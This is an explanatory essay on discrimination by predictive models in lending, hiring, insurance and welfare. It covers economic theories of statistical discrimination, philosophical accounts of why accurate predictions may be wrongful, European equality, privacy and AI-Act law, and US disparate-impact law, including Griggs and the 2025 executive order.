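In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described how an employer who dislikes nobody may still treat two groups differently. Suppose one group averages 60 on a measure of skill and another averages 50, and the employer's test is so noisy that an applicant's score should get only half the weight, with the other half going to her group's average. By the formula used earlier for credit scores, an applicant who scores 70 should get an estimate of 65 if she is in the first group and 60 if she is in the second. Both estimates are right on average, and an employer who ignored the group would make bigger mistakes. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The term strictly covers only decisions that use the group itself, which the bank's model doesn't do. But the bank has the same motive, since accurate predictions save it money.

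Accuracy can also benefit the people the bank refuses. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, imagines a bank that relaxes its cautious mortgage criteria to lend to more Black applicants. If many of the extra borrowers end up in foreclosure or bankruptcy, they may be worse off than if the bank had refused them, and the relaxed criteria could increase racial inequality. The bank would also have to recover its losses, perhaps by charging more to everyone who repays, including Blues. Without a model, people would make the forecasts. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, point out that human decision-makers may unknowingly treat people more harshly because of their race or gender.

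This defence is strong for an applicant with a 40% risk of default, but weaker for one with an 11% risk, who will very probably repay. It hardly applies to insurance, where a lower premium can't harm the customer who gets it.

The defence also assumes that the group's risk stays the same whatever the institution does. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, showed in 1973 that employers can make a belief true by acting on it. Suppose Greens and Blues are equally able. A promotion is worth £10,000 to any worker, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly across workers, from nothing to £10,000. The employer can't see who has trained, so it relies on a test. The test gives 20% of trained workers a clear pass and the other 80% an unclear result. It gives 80% of untrained workers a clear fail and the other 20% an unclear result. The employer promotes anyone who is at least two-thirds likely to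 have trained, and starts out believing that most Greens train and most Blues don't.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer does with an unclear result | Promotes | Refuses |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 20% |
| What training is worth to the worker | £8,000 | £2,000 |
| Workers who find it worth the cost | 80% | 20% |
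| Trained workers among the unclear results | 94% | 50% |

The employer is now right about both groups, and a model trained on the firm's records would make the same predictions. But if the employer had always promoted Blues with unclear results, as many Blues as Greens would have trained. An accurate prediction may therefore reflect a difference that earlier predictions caused.

### Disrespect, harm and subordination

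Philosophers who think that accurate predictions can be wrongful disagree about why. In earlier work, Eidelson argued that many kinds of discrimination are wrong because they fail to respect people's equality or autonomy. On this view, the bank does nothing wrong if it takes Blues' interests as seriously as Greens' and would refuse a Green with the same savings. Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them, which means treating them as less worthy of concern and respect from a position of power. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses, whatever its author intended. A notice that Blues must pay a deposit would demean them, but a rule about savings probably wouldn't. Hellman accepts that neutral rules are far less likely to demean people than explicit ones.

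Both accounts explain why St George's wronged the applicants it marked down for their names. But they imply that the bank does little wrong, even though its refusals keep Blues from buying homes just as effectively as contemptuous refusals would. Hellman's account also has to explain why sending a demeaning message is wrong even when it deprives the person of nothing she has a right to.

A refused applicant might complain instead that the bank has judged her by other people's behaviour. If her risk of default is 15%, 85 out of 100 people like her would have repaid. Yet the bank also judges the people it approves this way, and it could not lend at all without generalising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes narrower versions of the demand to treat people as individuals, such as avoiding generalisations about certain groups or using more detailed information.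 Eidelson would allow generalisations about race or sex if the decision-maker also considers how a person's own choices set her apart. But poor people who would repay often have little evidence that they would. A Green applicant with the same savings could also make the same complaint, so the complaint doesn't explain what is wrong with refusing three times as many Blues.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. On this account, refusing a Blue applicant with an 11% risk is probably wrong, while refusing one with a 40% risk may benefit her. The account has difficulty explaining why discrimination is wrong when it happens to leave the victim better off. If a firm rejects a woman because of her sex and goes bankrupt a month later, she may be better off, but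 most people would still say that the firm wronged her.

Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* gives several explanations of why discrimination is wrong. As *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman, 2020) summarises them, discrimination may unfairly subordinate people, deny them access to basic goods, or infringe their "deliberative freedoms", roughly the freedom to make choices about their lives without having to treat their race or sex as a burden. If most banks refuse Blues three times as often as Greens, fewer Blues will own homes or start businesses, and the group will keep its lower position whether or not anyone despises its members. A home loan might also count as a basic good, if people need one to live as the equals of others. On this theory, the bank can therefore act wrongly even if it makes no error and shows no contempt. But a single refusal barely changes the position of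 Blues as a group, so it is harder to explain why this bank has wronged this applicant.

### Compounding an earlier injustice

Hellman's later work offers an answer based on a duty not to compound injustice. Hellman (2018), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, applied this idea to neutral rules that disadvantage a group, and *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* extends it to models. The duty concerns how people should treat a victim of somebody else's injustice, and it is separate from any duty people may have to make society fairer or to compensate those they have wronged. If an action would compound the earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. Someone compounds an injustice when she takes the injustice or its immediate effects as her reason for acting, and thereby deepens or prolongs the harm.

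In Hellman's main example, Amy has suffered domestic abuse and is therefore more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. This is true even if she has left her abuser, because women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. The insurer uses the abuse to set the price and adds a financial cost to the physical and emotional harm. Hellman concludes that the insurer should not charge Amy more.

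Aliyah went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded, and she lacks the skills that employers want. An employer that turns her down cares about her skills, not about how she came to lack them. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, though less than the state, because it chose its hiring criteria and how much each should count.

Darnell, in the third example, earns less than he should because employers have discriminated against him. A lender who knows that using income disadvantages Black applicants replaces it with credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit history and his chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. A model with more features can therefore pick up more effects of the same injustice. Hellman thinks machine learning could also find predictors that past discrimination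 has affected less, but only if developers design it to do so. If adding this requirement makes the model much less accurate, the drop shows how much its accuracy depended on the injustice.

The duty gives the bank a reason to lend to Blues whose savings are low because of past exclusion, but the bank may have better reasons not to. Its average loss on a loan is:

loss = (risk of default − 10%) × £10,000

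The amount is £100 for an applicant with an 11% risk and £3,000 for one with a 40% risk. Hellman doesn't say how much an institution should be willing to lose. She suggests that the duty may matter only for people who narrowly miss the cut-off. The law's test for neutral rules likewise lets a good enough justification outweigh the harm to a group.

The bank will rarely know why a particular applicant has little money. Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason to lend weakens as injustice becomes a less likely cause. In another example, Brett is at a parole hearing. His father and brother are in prison, and people from such families are statistically more likely to reoffend. Many people would hesitate to hold that against him, although nobody has wronged him. Hellman allows that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune, but doesn't argue for it.

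### Objections to the duty

Hellman's duty may seem to forbid most selection on merit, because injustice has affected so many people's skills, health and savings. She answers that other reasons can outweigh the duty. For example, someone is allowed to leave a violent partner whose violence stems from abuse he suffered, even though leaving adds to the harm of that abuse. This meets the objection but makes the duty less useful as a guide. Unless Hellman can say when the duty prevails, a bank could acknowledge it in every case and still refuse loans to the same people.

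Others object that the duty falls on the wrong party, since employers held Blues back and the bank did not. Eidelson supports this objection with Hellman's own example of a business that opens near a competitor weakened by a robbery. Hellman says the newcomer compounds the injustice only if it opens there because of the robbery or its effects. Eidelson imagines a company that always opens where demand is unmet. The robbery helped create that demand, but he thinks staying away would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the help far more.

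Competition adds to the burden on an insurer that charges Amy the average rate, because it has to charge everyone else slightly more and may lose customers to companies that don't. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary, and cites a count of 42 US states that had banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. Such a law moves the cost to other policyholders, who are no more to blame for the abuse than the insurer is, so justifying it requires the view that sharing the cost is fairer than leaving it with Amy.

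Eidelson also doubts that using the effects of an injustice is wrong in itself. He thinks Amy's case is troubling because the insurer seems to accept domestic abuse as just another input to its calculation. To test this, he imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide on early release. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse has made him more prone to violence. The trait would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, and the state has no interest in where it came from. Eidelson sees no special wrong in this case. He thinks the state owes the prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off and equally dangerous. The same reasoning would clear the bank of compounding an injustice, because savings would help predict repayment in a just society too. By Eidelson's account, Hellman still holds that such acts are wrong in themselves, and says that her intuitions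 and his may simply differ.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, argues that a simpler duty, not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off, explains the same intuitions better. Suppose past exclusion has left two loan applicants equally poor. The bank refuses one because of her low savings, which the exclusion caused, and the other because she has just moved house, which is unrelated to the exclusion. Only the first refusal compounds an injustice in Hellman's sense, but both do further harm to someone who is unjustly poor. Anyone who finds the two refusals equally bad has a reason to prefer Lippert-Rasmussen's duty. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that algorithms rarely violate some versions of Hellman's duty.

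Eidelson himself objects to the bank because choosing the best prospects prolongs inequality that follows race or sex. He argues that such inequality does more damage than inequality spread at random. Stereotypes can confirm themselves, as in Arrow's theory. People who live in segregated neighbourhoods share the effects of one another's setbacks, and stigma reduces public sympathy for them. The bank would prolong this inequality even if its predictions were perfect. Real forecasts make it worse, because members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less like other successful people.

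This argument would apply even if the inequality had arisen innocently. It also covers cases that Hellman's duty does not, such as a needless height requirement that excludes most women. But it gives the refused applicant no complaint of her own. She has a claim to help only because lending to Blues would change the pattern, so an equally poor applicant who belongs to no such group has none. Eidelson accepts this, and also that the argument would support the bank's strict criteria if looser ones left Blues with more bankruptcies than homes.

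### Never classify, or do not entrench

There is a similar disagreement in discrimination law. On the anticlassification view, the law should stop institutions from sorting people by traits such as race. Moreau explains that race is irrelevant on this view to who should get a university place, so a university that rejects a white student because of his race wrongs him too, even if it has no other way to improve the position of a disadvantaged minority. In 2007 John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, wrote that the way to end racial discrimination was to "stop discriminating on the basis of race".

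On the antisubordination view, the law should stop practices that keep a group in a lower position. In 1976 the legal scholar Owen Fiss described the rule against classification, rejected it, and proposed asking instead whether a practice "aggravates (or perpetuates?) the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". On both views, a bank that refuses Blues out of dislike acts wrongly. The views conflict when the bank relies on data that accurately record past exclusion.

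| What the bank does | Anticlassification | Antisubordination |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a person's estimated risk for being Blue | Forbids | Objects |
| Uses savings, of which Blues have less | Allows | Objects, unless there is a good enough justification |
| Accepts Blues with a risk of up to 12% but Greens only up to 10% | Forbids | Favours, if the borrowers benefit |
| Chooses features that narrow the gap, then treats everyone alike | Disputed | Favours |

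Barocas and Selbst expect legal and political challenges to corrections such as the separate cut-off for Blues. The last row is difficult because the bank considers group membership when it designs the model but not when it assesses an applicant. The insurance method described earlier, which trains on customers' sex and then averages it out, is difficult for the same reason.

Classifying people can also make a prediction more accurate. A strict rule against classification would stop a court from adjusting COMPAS scores for sex, although women are less likely to reoffend than men with the same score.

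It is also unclear what counts as classifying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a model can decide on the basis of sex even if it has no data on sex. On their view, if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, then studying mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man, and a model that favours people with a mathematics degree is taking sex into account. Weinberger disagrees, and thinks researchers can still isolate the effect of sex by studying the signals that reveal it. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, and being kept poor is part of what it means to be Blue, then a bank that sorts applicants by savings is sorting them by group.

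## The right to non-discrimination in human rights and European law

A court that hears a Blue applicant's complaint has to decide whether the bank broke a rule, but it doesn't have to settle what it means to be Blue. In Europe, the rules come from human rights treaties, EU directives on equal treatment and, increasingly, laws on data and AI.

### The texts

Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, makes everyone equal before the law. It obliges states to prohibit discrimination on "any ground such as" race, sex, religion, property or birth. The list is open because it ends with "other status". The article applies to everything a state regulates, including areas that the rest of the Covenant does not cover, such as welfare payments.

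The UN conventions on racial discrimination (1965) and on discrimination against women (1979) define discrimination as a distinction that has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A state can therefore breach them by using a welfare model whose designers meant no harm.

Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list of grounds, but it protects people only in matters connected with the Convention's other rights, such as respect for private life. Protocol 12 extends the ban on discrimination to every right in national law and to anything a public authority does, though it binds only the countries that have ratified it. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, adds disability, age, sexual orientation and genetic features to the named grounds. It binds the EU's institutions, and national authorities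 when they apply EU law.

A rejected borrower or job applicant will mostly rely on the EU's equality directives, which member states must write into national law. An employer can't escape these rules by blaming the supplier of its software. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, holds the employer responsible when recruitment software discriminates.

### A model under the test for indirect discrimination

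Under the directives, direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, criterion or practice puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Suppose Blues are an ethnic minority in an EU country, and one of them challenges the bank's model. The model doesn't use group membership, but it refuses 30% of Blues and 10% of Greens.

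The score counts as a neutral practice, and the applicant probably doesn't have to explain which feature hurts her group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service exam that older and ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court applied a statute that implemented the EU directives and held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not its cause.

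EU law does not set how large a gap between groups must be to count as a particular disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice looked at a British employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women satisfied. The Court thought this gap did not seem large enough, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. The bank's gap is larger, as it approves 90% of Greens and 70% of Blues, so the applicant has a stronger case.

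The bank then has to justify its model. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and the model is appropriate if it predicts default. A lender whose model only reproduces its officers' past approvals would struggle to show that the model is appropriate. So would a hospital that ranks patients by expected cost when its aim is to find the sickest.

The model is necessary only if no other way of achieving the bank's aim would harm Blues less. If adding applicants' rent payments to the model would cut refusals of Blues to 20% without increasing losses, the bank should lose the case. If the change would cost the bank £50 a loan, the court has to judge, without a formula, whether avoiding that cost is proportionate to the harm to Blues.

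The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test, which requires an "objective and reasonable" justification but not proof of intent, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that such an open standard makes it hard to know in advance whether a practice is lawful.

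In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Court applied this legal test to psychological test results, which are similar to a model's score. Czech authorities used the results to decide which children to send to special schools with a simpler curriculum. By the applicants' count, about half of the Roma children in Ostrava went to such schools, compared with under 2% of other children. All the children took the same kind of test, but the Court saw a danger that the tests were biased against Roma children. It refused to accept the results as a justification for the difference and found indirect discrimination.

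### Who has to prove what

The claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. In a report for the Council of Europe, *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, Xenidis (2025) finds that this rule helps claimants less than it should when a model is involved, partly because some national courts demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden.

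Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a woman who applies for a loan on a bank's website and is refused. She doesn't know why she was refused or what share of women the bank refuses. Even if ten of her friends were also refused, she would not know how men fared. The institution can usually compare outcomes between groups itself. For example, the Dutch agency that pays student grants acknowledged that students with a non-European migration background had received higher risk scores under its fraud profile.

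Two older rulings of the Court of Justice offer some help. In *Danfoss* (1989), the employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. The Court held that once they showed a difference in average pay across a fairly large number of workers, the employer had to prove the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's file on the person it hired, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information. Neither ruling gives an individual borrower access to the approval rates she needs.

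In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Xenidis therefore puts more hope in equality bodies, some of which can investigate or sue without an individual victim. Two directives from 2024, which member states had to implement by June 2026, call for these bodies to have the staff and technical means to assess automated systems.

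Dutch cases show what such a body can do. Global Witness and a Dutch foundation brought the case about Facebook's job adverts using their own test adverts, so no rejected job-seeker had to come forward. Earlier, in 2023, the Netherlands Institute considered the case of Breeze, a dating app company that suspected its matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025), the Institute decided that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

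### A measure aimed at a district

In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered an electricity company's practice of placing meters six or seven metres up on pylons in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, where residents could not easily read them. In other districts, the company installed them at 1.7 metres. It said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma herself, complained. The Court held that she could rely on the ban on race discrimination because the measure harmed her along with her Roma neighbours.

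The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. It said that if the company had acted because most residents were Roma, it had discriminated directly, and its remarks blaming Roma for most of the illegal connections suggested that it had. Otherwise the practice was, in principle, indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the high meters stigmatised everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with anything. The Court thought this harm was probably disproportionate. A fraud model that raises every resident's score because of past offences nearby is open to the same objection.

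### Is copying a biased past direct discrimination?

The simple case is a score that openly uses a protected characteristic. A Finnish tribunal found that the lender Svea Ekonomi had discriminated directly by using a credit score that gave men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

The model that predicted loan officers' approvals from postcodes is harder to classify. It treats everyone in the Blue postcode alike, including the Greens who live there, which suggests indirect discrimination. Xenidis expects courts to take this view unless a proxy is "inextricably" linked with a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is with sex.

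A claimant can reply that the model gives weight to the postcode only because the officers approved fewer Blues. If so, her group is the underlying reason for her refusal. Harm to some Greens doesn't defeat her claim, since harm to a non-Roma shopkeeper didn't rule out direct discrimination in *CHEZ*. But the Bulgarian judges had to ask why the company chose that district, and a bank that trained its model in good faith made no comparable choice. The argument is therefore strongest against a bank that knew its officers had been prejudiced and used their decisions anyway.

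Whether discrimination counts as direct or indirect matters because EU law allows only a few fixed exceptions for direct discrimination, whereas a bank can try to justify indirect discrimination by showing that its model works. Under the European Convention, a state can try to justify either kind. The groups challenging the French family benefits agency's risk score have asked France's highest administrative court to refer questions to the Court of Justice, which could rule on how these categories apply to algorithms.

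*Test-Achats* (2011) shows how strict the rule on direct discrimination can be. An EU directive barred insurers from using sex to set premiums and benefits, but let member states keep an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged the exception. Without disputing the statistics, the Court of Justice held that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment, and struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012.

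The Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let motor insurers charge more for powerful engines, even though more men than women drive cars with them. An insurer can likewise charge smokers more. But if its model leaves out sex, part of the surcharge may reflect sex rather than smoking, like the £50 in the earlier example. A woman who smokes could argue that this part is unjustified.

### Groups and fields that the directives leave out

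The directives cover different fields for different characteristics. National law may go further.

| Characteristic | Work | Social security | Schools | Goods and services, including loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

A bank whose model gives disabled customers lower scores therefore breaches none of these directives, though an employer whose model did the same to disabled applicants might. The race directive also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and the Dutch childcare-benefits model used nationality.

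Some proxies fall outside the law because a court sees no link with a listed ground. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its close partners. The Court of Justice held that a country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. It also found no indirect discrimination, because the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group. A model that penalises foreign birth in general might therefore not count as ethnic discrimination.

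Other groups have no listed characteristic. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an online shop that charges more to people who use a web browser whose users pay less attention to prices. The directives also omit poverty, which is more serious. Belgium stopped using OASIS, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2023 after researchers exposed a risk of discrimination against poor people. Article 14 and the Charter are more flexible, because their open lists include property and social origin. However, the Court of Justice refused in 2014 to add obesity to the grounds in the employment directive, so the Charter's open list does not add grounds to the closed lists in the directives.

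### Privacy law in place of equality law

Claimants who cannot prove discrimination have sometimes won on privacy grounds. SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, linked data from many government agencies to pick out people worth investigating. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it lacked adequate safeguards. The judges noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and saw a risk that it would connect people with fraud because of low income or a migration background. They could not tell whether the system avoided this, because its risk model was secret.

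A higher Dutch court later relied on this judgment in a case about GALOP II, a project that used a risk model to choose addresses for checks on welfare claimants. One claimant said the authorities had selected him on discriminatory grounds. Because nobody could establish how the model had chosen his address, the court held that the authorities had not refuted his suspicion and declared the home visits unlawful. The ruling comes close to making secrecy itself a reason to shift the burden of proof.

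The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An institution may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

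In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, agencies could have argued that they only calculated scores and that the decisions were made by lenders. But the protection can still fail to apply when staff take part. The District Court of The Hague rejected a request for information from a customer whose accounts the bank Bunq had blocked, because an algorithm had only flagged a payment and employees had carried out the remaining steps.

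In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit agency's profile of her, but the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. The agency could not simply give her a formula, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must examine the information and decide how much of it to disclose to her.

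An applicant who learns that another postcode would have got her the loan has some initial evidence for a discrimination claim, but she still doesn't know how the model treats her group. The rules may also change, since a separate proposal described in the National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would amend the GDPR itself.

### What the AI Act adds

Equality law mostly operates after someone has suffered harm, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that apply before a system reaches the market. Its main rules on bias cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used to select students or job applicants, judge creditworthiness, award public benefits, or assist the police and immigration officials.

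The provider, which develops the system, must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The second duty matters more for historical records, because an accurate record of a prejudiced decision contains no error. Under the Act, providers must pay special attention to outputs that influence later inputs, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies, lenders and some insurers must also assess which groups it might harm.

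Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, argues that this is product-safety law. It treats bias as a technical fault and leaves equality law to decide whether a result is discriminatory. Similarly, Xenidis points out that if a provider follows the technical standards that will spell out the duties, its system is presumed to comply with the Act, but not with equality law. A bank whose model fully complies with the Act could therefore still lose a discrimination case brought by the Blue applicant.

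Testing for discrimination often requires data that the GDPR restricts, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the restricted list. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use restricted data to find and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, replaced this provision with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, meaning organisations that use a system. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

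The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still allows organisations to use sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Organisations must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them after correcting the bias. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity and strong safeguards in January 2026. Keeping the data from other parties protects customers but may make independent audits harder.

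Article 4a states that it does not require those it newly covers to test. For example, a bank that buys a credit model may now be able to use its customers' ethnicity to check the results, but the article does not require it to do so.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring, credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers can keep selling a system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date without meeting these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended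 for public authorities.

EU leaders presented these changes as technical simplification. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) reports that many civil society organisations disagree. The effect on bias is mixed, because more organisations may now test their models, but the providers who will have to test theirs have at least sixteen more months to comply. Equality law and the GDPR apply in the meantime. The Omnibus also requires equality bodies to request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they already have to ask a company directly.

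### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

In 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Xenidis reports that in December 2025 it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. Article 10 of the Framework Convention requires states to ensure that the development and use of AI respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. They must also take measures to overcome inequalities and achieve "fair, just and equitable outcomes", in line with their existing human rights obligations.

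A state could meet the first duty by banning discriminatory welfare models, but the second may also require it to address inequalities that an accurate model would reproduce. The convention lets each state choose its measures. It does not require a public register of the systems that authorities use, although the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly had called for one in 2020. Someone refused because of a model's output would still need a national law to sue under.

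## United States law: the disparate-impact test and the federal withdrawal from it

In the United States, a rejected job applicant can sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 courts have applied it to neutral rules with unequal effects as well as to deliberate exclusion. American lawyers call liability for unequal effects disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination in Europe. The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, although applicants can still sue on their own.

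### Griggs and the three steps

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company already required new recruits to the better-paid departments to have a high school diploma, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. White employees hired before the company introduced these requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

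In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs, even though the Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. Both requirements kept out Black workers, many of whom had attended inferior segregated schools, and the company had not shown that either was related to job performance. The diploma accurately recorded who had finished school, but the company had never checked whether finishing school mattered for the work.

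A 1989 ruling, *Wards Cove*, made such claims harder by leaving workers to disprove the employer's justification. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII in three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a gap between groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
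3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Applicants normally have to identify which part of the hiring process caused the harm. If the parts can't be separated, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, which may help someone challenging a model with hundreds of interacting features.

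For the first step, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule from their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants:

white selection rate = 48 ÷ 80 = 60%

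Black selection rate = 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

ratio = 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5

To pass, the employer would have had to hire at least 20 of the Black applicants. The ratio ignores sample size. If a firm hires four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap. In the first example, chance is an unlikely explanation, since an employer who picked 60 of the 120 applicants at random would produce so large a gap only about twice in a thousand tries.

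The rule can also miss a large difference. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects the second group ten times as often.

### A model that predicts its own label

Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, expect most claims against models to fail at the second step. For example, a firm might train its hiring model on ratings from managers who have always marked Black employees one point too low. The firm could show that the model's scores closely track the ratings, because it was trained to predict them. Duke Power had no such evidence for its tests. If a court accepts good ratings as a job-related aim, a model that predicts them well will almost always look justified, even if the ratings are biased.

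The third step may not help the applicant either. She needs another model that serves the employer's purpose about as well, and if the court judges performance by the same ratings, the model that copies the managers' bias will score higher. She also rarely has the data needed to search for less discriminatory models.

The law professor Pauline Kim agrees that this reading would make the defence nearly automatic, but denies that Title VII requires it. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), she relies on a clause that forbids employers to "classify" workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. In her view, if a model disadvantages a protected group, the employer should have to show more than a correlation with the label. It should have to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that faults in the data do not explain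 the disadvantage.

Older case law gives some support to an applicant who challenges a model trained on supervisors' ratings. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its tests with a study that compared employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. The 1978 guidelines likewise tell employers to consider whether supervisors' ratings are biased. The case and the guidelines would help the applicant less if the model were trained on a label such as sales or length of service, which records something that happened.

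### The executive order and the first new rules

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), all agencies had to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the administration had to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court-approved settlements that relied on that theory. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* adds that the order pushed agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the agencies had already won.

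Although an executive order cannot repeal a statute, agencies can change their own regulations. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and does not mention effects. The transport and education departments have pursued the same change for the bodies they fund.

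The Title VI change matters because only the agencies could enforce those regulations against unequal effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people cannot sue under them on that basis. If a police force funded by the Justice Department uses crime forecasts that send most patrols to Black neighbourhoods, residents can no longer ask the department to act on the effect alone. They need evidence of intent or must rely on another law.

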